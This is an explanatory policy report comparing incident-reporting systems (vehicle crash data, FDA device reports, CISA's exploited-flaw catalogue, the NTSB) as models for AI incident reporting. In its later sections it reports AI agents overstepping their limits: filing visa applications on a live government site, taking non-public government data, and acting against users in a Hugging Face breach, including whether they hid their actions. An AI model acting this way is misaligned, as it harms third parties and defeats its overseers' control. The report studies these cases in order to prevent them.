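Tesla doesn't publish comparable mileage for its robotaxis, so journalists have had to estimate it. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from the federal data. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared that with a Tesla benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. If the cars had driven twice as far, the ratio would fall from four to two. The 14 crashes could also include some in which another driver hit the robotaxi. But human safety monitors rode in the cars and may have prevented crashes, which would make the system look better than it was.

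Comparisons between carmakers are even less reliable for driver assistance. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, says in *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* that it had earlier reported Tesla leading this category by thousands of crashes. Tesla has also sold many cars that send data back to it, and NHTSA warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more. By contrast, Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, says Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators contacted it after a month.

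Some researchers avoid the mileage problem by studying what kinds of crashes happen instead of how often. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) looks for groups of similar crashes in 2,703 federal records, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the federal reports with a national sample of human crashes. A city can't use either study to predict whether it will have more crashes or fewer.

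### Who has used the crash records

Journalists have made the most visible use of these records. Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems that redacted every crash narrative in full. In May 2026 it released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though a few were worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving. The release followed months of critical coverage and came shortly after IIHS and Consumer Reports complained to NHTSA about redactions, so press pressure is a plausible cause, but *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) says the reason is unclear. Tesla's driver assistance reports remain heavily redacted.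 Electrek is matching them one by one to fatal crashes in local news, in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

Insurers could use the records in the pricing method described above, but there is no documented case of an insurer adopting it or changing a premium because of the federal data. Insurers also have their own claims, which record what a crash cost. Their clearest use of the records so far is the study by the institute they fund.

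City and state officials get the same redacted spreadsheets as everyone else, because NHTSA says the law forbids it from giving them more. The association of state motor vehicle agencies filed comments in support of continuing the collection (*Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*, 2026), and state highway safety officials issued a statement on the IIHS study the day it came out (GHSA, 2026). Neither action is documented as leading to a change in a permit or local rule. San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder did urge California's lawmakers to let residents vote on whether autonomous cars may operate locally, but she was responding to the deaths of animals hit by the cars, not to a pattern in the data.

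There is also no documented case of a developer changing its cars after reading a rival's crash record. It could have happened privately, since engineers have no reason to announce it. Waymo did use the data publicly, welcoming the IIHS study as confirmation of its own analyses, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

In one small but clear case, crash reports changed a research decision. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tests how cars cope when their perception fails, chose its test scenarios partly based on the kinds of road in the reports. It used the crash counts only as context and warned against reading them as estimates of risk.

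The regulator's own use of the reports is better documented. NHTSA says the driver assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. In September 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to its letter to the company, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency in June 2026 about statistical problems in Tesla's safety figures (Senator Markey's office), but no result is documented.

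### Medical devices

The FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. The reports cover the product, the event, the patient's outcome and the person reporting (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, 2024). The FDA uses the same form for problems with surgical clamps and with software that looks for strokes on brain scans.

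Missing detail is a serious problem in reports on AI-enabled devices. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 of these reports in a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. They judged that AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%), but 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. Lyell and colleagues had earlier examined 266 reports and traced 82% of the events to the data fed into the device, such as a poor image. User mistakes accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Hospitals could respond by training staff, though neither study tracked what hospitals did.

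Some reports also arrive late. In a 2025 study in *The BMJ*, Everhart and colleagues checked more than four million manufacturers' reports on devices of all kinds. They found that 71% had reached FDA within the required 30 days, while 9% had taken more than six months.

A harder problem is that the form describes an event, and some AI failures never produce one that anybody notices. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and its stroke software then misses three strokes in a hundred instead of two. Each missed stroke looks like an ordinary difficult case, so no doctor has a reason to file a report. Only a comparison of many scans would reveal the change. The crash records have a similar gap, because a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching anything has not crashed, and the order doesn't require a report. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern"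 of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal).

### Whether raw records do more harm than good

Carmakers object that the published records mislead people. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, argues that data without the number of vehicles or miles can't support valid comparisons or sound policy, and it wants NHTSA to drop driver assistance from the order. It also says that NHTSA underestimates the work of reporting, because companies must check every crash they hear of to see whether it qualifies. Companies submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year to a separate federal programme from 2018 to 2022. A separate problem is that a carmaker that invests in telemetry to find its crashes will look worse in a raw ranking than one that waits for customers to complain, which discourages the investment.

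The objection is right about raw totals, but withholding the records would make the errors harder to fix. Teoh and colleagues could exclude collisions with parking gates and scraped undercarriages only because they could read the crash narratives. Tesla's redactions prevented anyone from doing this for its robotaxis. For months, readers knew there had been 14 crashes but not how many were other drivers' fault, so the secrecy probably hurt Tesla's reputation more than the facts would have. It also hid the role of remote operators, which matters to anyone judging the software.

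Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that an account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to forbid the redaction of whole narratives, require monthly mileage reports by location, and keep one up-to-date record per crash. It also suggested raising the reporting threshold to the level at which human drivers report crashes to police, which would reduce the companies' workload. These changes seem a better response to the carmakers than publishing less, but NHTSA has so far declined most of them.

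The cost argument is weaker. NHTSA estimates that the order costs companies a total of about $2.4 million a year in staff time, or about $23,000 each on average. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would matter little to a large carmaker, though it might matter to a start-up.

### What would work for chatbots and agents

Much of the crash order could transfer to AI agents. Its reporting triggers are facts that a company can check without deciding who was at fault, such as a deployed airbag. For an agent, the triggers might be entering an outside computer system without permission, moving money, or deleting files that its user wanted to keep. The Hugging Face breach would easily have met the first trigger, although it fell outside California's law. A version of the 30-second rule would also help, because a developer could not avoid reporting by pointing out that a person had taken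 over, or had clicked "approve", just before the damage.

The order's approach to secrecy is also worth copying. NHTSA publishes everything on the form except personal information and three fields that companies may claim as confidential, whereas California exempts its AI incident reports from public records law. NHTSA also names the companies, so it doesn't have to disguise which of a handful of developers filed a report. But narratives of chatbot incidents need more protection than those of crashes, because a report on harmful medical advice may be useless without the conversation, whereas a crash report can leave out what the passengers were discussing. An agency would probably have to publish a separate, short account and let approved researchers see the original.

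A reporting programme should collect mileage, or its equivalent, from the start. NHTSA left mileage out in 2021 and now argues that adding it would change the programme's purpose and burden. An AI agency could avoid that argument by requiring developers to file the number of agent runs along with their first incident reports.

The rule that one report per crash is usually enough would work badly for AI agents. A robotaxi company normally knows most of what happened in a crash. With an agent, the developer may have the logs, the business using the agent may know what instructions it was given, and a third party may know what damage it did. Wei and Heim suggest pesticide reporting as a model for harm that is spread out like this. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute information, because none of them sees the whole problem.

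Chatbots would produce far more reports than cars do. Teoh and colleagues had fewer than a thousand incidents and already call reading the narratives by hand unsustainable. Language models could sort the reports first, with people checking a sample, but they can't recover what a company left out. IIHS complains that carmakers write "minor damage" for anything from a scratched bumper to a broken rear windshield. A form for AI incidents would need specific questions about what the agent changed and whether anyone managed to undo it.

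## Official lists of what to fix first

A priority list identifies a few known faults that everyone should fix before the rest, whereas crash records leave readers to work out what to do. The best-studied example comes from software security. Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers are already using.

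The catalogue exists because organisations can't fix every flaw. More than 25,000 new flaws became public in 2022, according to *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, an account of the programme by CISA staff Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which on average fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, according to a study that CISA relied on in *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue. A team that fixed flaws in order of arrival would therefore spend nearly all its time on ones that nobody was attacking.

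### How a flaw gets onto the list

CISA applies three tests before adding a flaw to its list. The flaw must have a CVE number, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-40217. CISA must also have credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw or trying to. Failed attacks count, but researchers' demonstrations and internet scans for vulnerable machines don't. Finally, defenders must be able to do something about the flaw. CISA's staff search for a patch and press the manufacturer if they can't find one, but they will also accept another suitable mitigation.

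*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) counts 244,134 flaws published between April 2021 and October 2026, of which only 1,007 (0.41%) were in the catalogue. A quarter of those were in it within a day of publication and half within 15 days, but the slowest quarter took more than 117 days.

Each entry names the product, the action to take and a date by which US federal agencies must take it. It doesn't name the organisations that attackers hit. The usual deadline was three weeks until June 2026, when CISA replaced the original order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of a repair by four questions:

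- Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies can therefore also use the new order to decide what to put off, which an overworked team may value just as much.

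The orders bind only federal civilian agencies, and the first one had no penalty for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek notes. Many other organisations follow the catalogue without visiting CISA's website, because companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Tenable and Qualys have built it into their security products. The European Union's own list of exploited flaws is almost a copy of the catalogue. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that only 4 of the list's 1,632 records did not come from CISA.

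However, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out that such a catalogue contains only what its maintainer observed and chose to publish, and CISA chooses with federal agencies in mind. A flaw in software that only European hospitals use might never appear, and one of those hospitals could wrongly take its absence as reassurance.

### Whether the list makes anyone faster

Most of the measurements come from companies that sell security products. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses internet scans from one such company, Bitsight. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches drew partly on another vendor's data, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes a study by a third vendor, Qualys. CISA has also published its own figures.

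| Source | Sample and period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards (Bitsight) | Over 1 million organisations, mainly 2023, internet-facing flaws only | Median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 for unlisted ones |
| Goldstein and colleagues (CISA) | Organisations whose repairs CISA tracks, from November 2021 to 2023 | Listed flaws fixed 9 days sooner on average, or 36 days sooner if internet-facing |
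| Verizon, reported by CyberScoop | Over 13,000 organisations, 2025 | 26% of listed flaws fully fixed, with a median of 43 days (38% and 32 days a year earlier) |
| Qualys, reported by VPN Central | 10,000 organisations over four years | Critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63% |

Verizon's median of 43 days and Bitsight's median of 174 days aren't comparable. Bitsight scans organisations from outside, whether or not they are interested in security, while Verizon's sample probably leans towards organisations that already pay someone to look for flaws.

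Listed flaws are also more dangerous, which may explain part of Bitsight's gap between 174 and 621 days. Nearly 60% of them had the top severity rating, "critical", compared with 30% of unlisted flaws. Edwards compared flaws of equal severity and found that organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were listed, and high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. The catalogue made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

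Even the factor of 2.6 probably overstates the list's effect. Attackers are using every listed flaw, so manufacturers and the press often warn about it too. Edwards's report suggests that influences besides the list can have a large effect. Organisations fixed flaws used in ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, yet CISA did not publicly label the ransomware flaws until October 2023. For most of the period, organisations must have been responding to something else about those flaws.

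Comparing federal agencies with other organisations avoids part of this problem, since both face the same flaws and read the same news. Federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. This is decent evidence that a binding order works, though federal agencies may also differ in size and budget. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of publication by itself.

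CISA's own figures come closer to measuring voluntary use. Goldstein and colleagues report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. But the second group had volunteered for scanning, so they were unusually keen to fix flaws, and they had the scan results as well as the list.

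No published study seems to have isolated the effect of listing. Because some flaws wait weeks to enter the catalogue, a researcher could check whether private companies began repairing those flaws faster on the day of listing, compared with similar flaws that were still unlisted. Until somebody does this, it seems fair to assume that the catalogue speeds up some repairs outside government, but by much less than the headline figures imply.

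### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The catalogue has grown much faster since the summer. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in the same part of 2025. Most of the increase came from August onwards, when CISA added 152 flaws, or about nine a week, compared with 72 a year earlier.

AI is a plausible cause, but the count can't prove it, because more entries could mean more attacks, better detection or faster work at CISA. CISA has, however, seen AI-assisted attacks directly. Its alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), describes numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of a break-in. These agents target the same flaws as before, but faster and at more organisations. The list therefore still covers the right flaws, but defenders have less time to fix them.

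The three-day deadline is partly a response to this. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, predicted in June that three-day deadlines would be common and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. He was right that they would be common. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* shows that seven of the nine flaws added from 27 November to 4 December had three-day deadlines.

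Verizon's data shows that organisations were already repairing flaws more slowly in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that this was before the surge in AI-assisted research by attackers. Some attacks also come too early for a priority list to protect the first victims, though a list can still limit how far those attacks spread. In the older study behind CISA's 2021 order, attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day the flaws became public.

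### Britain's register of national risks

The UK government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, ranks emergencies such as floods, pandemics and power failures. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Likelihood is the chance of it happening in the next two years for malicious acts, or the next five for everything else. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and 5 means above 25%. Impact combines deaths, economic cost, disrupted services and other damage. The 2025 edition scores a pandemic 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a chance between 5% and 25%.

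AI has no score of its own in that edition. The government treats it as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and covers it in a separate analysis published in July 2025. That makes sense for gradual harms such as job losses, but less sense for a single event such as an agent breaking into a government portal one morning in June.

Local authorities have a legal reason to use the national assessment because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires them and the emergency services to assess the risks in their own areas. Businesses have no duty to read the register, and there is little evidence that they act on it. A House of Lords committee criticised the secrecy of the classified version in 2021, and the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that planners had relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza.

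The two lists help with different decisions. A hospital board could use a risk register to decide how much to spend on security overall. The hospital's IT staff need to know which server to update by Thursday, and they can't work that out from a likelihood score of 4.

### What an AI list would need

CISA's catalogue includes flaws in AI software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added several in September 2026, including one in LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to language models. Those are ordinary programming errors with CVE numbers. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed could not go into the catalogue, because no attacker was involved and nobody has identified a flaw in a particular piece of code.

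A list for failures like that one would first need stable names. A CVE number identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product, but a model's behaviour can change with every update, and several companies' models may fail in the same way. A name should be more specific than "hallucination", which is too broad to act on, without being as narrow as "Model X invented a drug dose on 3 March". A useful name would probably describe the setup that allows the failure, because readers can check for that setup and change it.

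Listing an AI failure would also require proof that it happens outside the laboratory. CISA can list a flaw after a single credible attack. One case should be enough for AI too when an agent enters a system it shouldn't, but not when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, because every chatbot does so occasionally. For wrong answers, the agency would need to know how often they occur, or at least have similar reports from several unconnected organisations.

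Finally, each entry needs a remedy and an owner. Assigning an owner is difficult even for ordinary software. Edwards describes security teams that find the flaws but depend on a separate IT team to install the patches. With AI, the work could fall to the model's developer, the firm that built the application or the organisation using it. If an entry is addressed to all three, each may wait for the others to act.

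Here is what one entry might look like. The format, number and deadlines are invented, but the evidence comes from 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | AI-2026-007: agent with open internet access acts on an outside system that its task does not require |
| Evidence | A model filed 20 visa applications on a live US government site after a practice form failed to load. An agent researching medical spending took non-public data from an Australian government portal. |
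| Applies to | Any organisation whose agent can submit forms or run commands online |
| How to check | From the agent's own environment, try to open a harmless website that it doesn't need. If the page loads, this entry applies. |
| Remedy | Block all addresses except those on a short approved list |
| If that isn't possible | Remove the agent's ability to submit anything, or have a person approve each submission |
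| Owner | The organisation running the agent, or its supplier if only the supplier controls network access |
| Deadline | 14 days, or 3 if the agent can reach patient records or payments |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if an agent gets round the remedy |

At the hospital whose agent fills in insurance forms, a member of the security staff runs the check, and the page loads. The agent needs only the hospital's records system and three insurers' websites, so the hospital permits those four addresses and blocks the rest. The agent could still send the wrong patient's file to one of the insurers, so that failure needs its own entry with a different remedy.

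Both pieces of evidence came from developers' tests, so a strict agency might reject them. But unlike a laboratory demonstration, the tests reached real government systems, and a hospital's agent could do so for the same reason.

An entry like this does not have to name companies, which helps where readers could otherwise guess who filed a report. An agency could keep the reports confidential and still publish the check and the remedy, just as CISA lists a flaw without naming the victims. But the agency would first have to receive the reports, which is unlikely under a definition as narrow as California's.

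### Failures that nobody can patch

CISA lists a flaw only if an effective remedy exists. An AI list with the same rule might be very short, because many AI failures have no patch. A developer can't correct one line of code to stop a model from inventing drug doses, and retraining may reduce the problem without ending it.

However, some remedies don't require a patch. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) examines the catalogue from the viewpoint of people who run industrial control systems, who can rarely patch quickly and have to plan around workarounds and other mitigations. CISA's November alert similarly advises anyone who can't patch soon to consider taking the machine out of service or adding other controls. Organisations that use AI can likewise limit what an agent may reach, require a second check before it acts, or stop using it for that task.

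This answer works well for agents, because the damage depends on permissions that the user controls. It works less well for a hiring tool that ranks some applicants unfairly. An employer can't fix the ranking by restricting the tool's internet access, and a person who reviews the shortlist never sees the applicants left off it. The employer could test the tool with matched applications or stop using it, but both cost money, and stopping also loses the tool's benefits. Human approval is also weak because somebody who approves 200 forms a day will soon stop reading them.

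In one respect, accidental AI failures, such as an agent opening the wrong website, should be easier to prioritise than software flaws, because nobody is trying to get around the list. Attackers can switch to unlisted flaws once defenders concentrate on the listed ones, which is why *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* warns against judging a patching rule only by past attacks. Fraudsters who use AI would adapt in the same way. Accidents also usually give defenders more time, so a three-day deadline would seldom be justified.

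Measuring the results of an AI list would be harder. Bitsight can compare listed and unlisted flaws because it can detect many of them from outside, at a million organisations, without asking permission, but nobody can scan the internet to see which hospitals have restricted their AI agents. To learn whether its list worked, an agency would have to survey organisations or pay for audits, ideally starting before it published the first entry.

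## Investigation reports and their safety recommendations

An investigation report takes far longer to write than a priority-list entry, which is only a few lines on what to fix, because investigators must work out from a single event which fixes would have prevented it. The best-known investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents.

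### From four missing bolts to advice for airlines

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to secure the panel were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to document removed parts and put them back. The board also found that ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, contributed. A "probable cause" is the explanation the evidence best supports, and it doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof.

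The report came out after 17 months, with 19 new recommendations to the FAA and Boeing. The board also repeated five older ones, some of them to airline associations. Investigators also found that crews lacked hands-on training with their oxygen equipment, and that a sudden loss of pressure could injure small children sitting on a parent's lap. Both findings could help airlines whose planes had no missing bolts.

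According to PolicyRisk, the board's legal powers include issuing subpoenas, taking sworn testimony and inspecting wreckage and test records. The board also depends on help from the companies involved. It has only about 400 staff, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and the FAA to join the fact-finding, but it does the analysis itself. This creates conflicts of interest. Boeing, for example, knows more than anyone about how its doors are built, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Safety in the Skies* that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite these conflicts.

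Federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky. This separates the investigation from legal blame, but the board still reports who did what, and it named Boeing in the probable cause of the Alaska accident. According to ETSC's *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019), a briefing from a European road safety group, only independent investigations have the sole task of establishing the facts in order to learn from them. Police and regulators have other aims, and a regulator may have made mistakes of its own. Congress moved the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 for this reason. An investigator employed by the FAA might have found it harder to write the sentence about the FAA's oversight.

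### What happens to the recommendations

The board's recommendations are not binding. The board asks each recipient for a reply, decides whether the reply is good enough, and publishes the result in a searchable database under labels such as "Closed—Acceptable Action" or "Closed—Unacceptable Action". A journalist or a senator can therefore look up which recommendations the FAA has turned down.

The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations to over 2,470 recipients. Of the 13,000 or so that it has closed, recipients carried out 82%. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate at 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, so it has hardly moved, although these seem to be running totals, which change slowly anyway. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. (NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 and 9 for the same year,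 which is a similar ratio.)

The 82% figure makes the board's record look somewhat better than it is because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued 50 recommendations in its final report. Six months later, NTSB (2026) published a statement from its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, about those still open. The FAA, which receives most of the aviation recommendations, also does worse than the average. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by journalists in Indiana, found that nearly 25% of the board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had been closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

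Rejecting a recommendation can have fatal consequences. In 1988 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, and the board asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in holds of that type. The FAA decided that the benefit didn't justify the cost. In May 1996 a fire in the same type of hold brought down ValuJet flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The board listed the FAA's failure to require the equipment among the probable causes, and the FAA required it in 1998. Any airline could have installed the equipment in 1988 without waiting for a rule, but most didn't, which suggests that publishing a recommendation may not be enough when the fix is expensive.

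Cheaper fixes are adopted more often. According to NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, the board's recommendations after a 2022 seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, led to clearer assembly procedures and better inspection criteria for the DHC-3 Otter, the type of aircraft involved. The board also counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, meaning improvements that its work brought about without a formal recommendation, so this is the most relevant figure for decentralised actors. But the board does the counting itself, and some of those who acted were presumably regulators.

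### Whether accident boards save lives

Stein and colleagues claim that accident investigation cut transport deaths only in high-income countries, citing *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Fielding, Lo and Yang, 2010). That paper's abstract covers only the American board and doesn't mention income groups or compare countries. It proposes the board as a model for other industries, such as finance, and calls its recommendations "remarkably effective" at reducing deaths when regulators and industry adopt them. It therefore seems best not to rely on the part of the claim about high-income countries until someone supplies another source.

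The American evidence is favourable but weak. Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014), in *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, also suggest that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contributed to the fall in airline accidents and deaths. But engines, radar, weather forecasting and pilot training all improved over the same decades, so the board's effect is hard to separate from theirs by studying one country. In its *Status Definitions*, archived in 2008, the NTSB said it did no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations. A more convincing study would compare countries that set up boards at different times, though fatal airline accidents are so rare that it might need decades of data.

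Poorer countries might well benefit less, if only because investigations need money and specialists. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 met the commitments states had made under the international aviation convention. It attributes this partly to accidents becoming so rare that many states have lost the ability to investigate them.

### Learning from flights that landed safely

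In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had no way of hearing the warning. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System exists largely because of that crash. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year. Each one goes through several steps:

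- Analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read the report and look for hazards that need urgent attention.
- If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the person who sent it.
- NASA removes names, airlines and flight numbers, and replaces the exact date and time with the month and a rough time of day. It returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy.
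- If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or an aircraft manufacturer.
- The anonymous account goes into the public database, and NASA uses some accounts in a monthly newsletter for pilots.

Suppose three crews report that two switches in the same cockpit look alike and that they nearly pressed the wrong one. NASA can alert the manufacturer before anyone crashes, without revealing which airline the crews work for, but it can't order the manufacturer to move the switch.

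The system clearly succeeds at getting people to report. NASA has received more than two million reports and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. There is much less evidence that the system prevents accidents. NASA asks those who receive alerts what they did about them, and some describe specific repairs, but they might have found the problem anyway. Counts of voluntary reports can't show whether the system prevents accidents either. Crashes like TWA's have become less common, but this could also be due to the alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which the same accident prompted the FAA to require.

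### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Barnabi, in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*, notes that the NTSB was its model. Its part-time members were government officials and experts from private companies.

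Its best-known report, from April 2024, covered an attack in which hackers linked to China read senior US officials' messages through Microsoft's online email service in summer 2023. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also expanded its security programme to include the board's recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The programme had begun five months before the report, so the report doesn't fully explain Microsoft's actions, but few published findings are so clearly linked to what a company did next. The board had no power to order any of these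 changes, but a customer as large as the US government was watching how Microsoft responded, which would not be true for most companies.

The effect on other companies is harder to see. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* describes the board as increasingly influential in how organisations respond to threats, but it relies on the judgment of people in the field and does not measure what organisations changed.

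The board's membership was also its most criticised feature. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* calls the mix of government and industry "unique and valuable", but some members worked for companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with Microsoft in parts of its business. Members could withdraw from a review, but critics told a Senate committee in January 2024 that this was not enough, and that the board needed full-time staff and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. The board also had no subpoena power, so a company could decline to help. The NTSB has the same conflict when Boeing joins an investigation, but its permanent staff do the analysis, and board members who work for no company cast the final vote.

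On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was in the middle of reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that some observers had considered the board one of the few bright spots at CISA, the agency that supported it. Four Democratic senators asked the department to bring it back that May, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), but the department doesn't seem to have replaced it.

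If an executive order set up an AI investigation board, the executive branch could also end it. Dismissing the members of the National Transportation Safety Board would not abolish it, because an act of Congress established the board and requires it to investigate.

### What outside investigators could do at OpenAI

No country has an equivalent board for AI. The closest equivalent so far is a private investigation of the Hugging Face breach, an incident that fell below California's reporting threshold. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, called for independent investigations of serious incidents. It had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR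 thought a full investigation would need.

OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the incident on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in detail. They had less access than METR's proposal called for:

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
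|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, most missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for the origins of the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |

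The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether the test contributed. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out similar behaviour during training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They reported that it had removed nothing important, except in cases they marked in the text.

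Some readers thought these terms were too generous to OpenAI. One, commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, accused the company of demanding very restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The criticism is fair about the scope, but the investigators also got help from OpenAI's staff and more data whenever they found a gap, which a hostile investigation might not have. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They revised their account substantially each time. If they had published after the first visit, they would have relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

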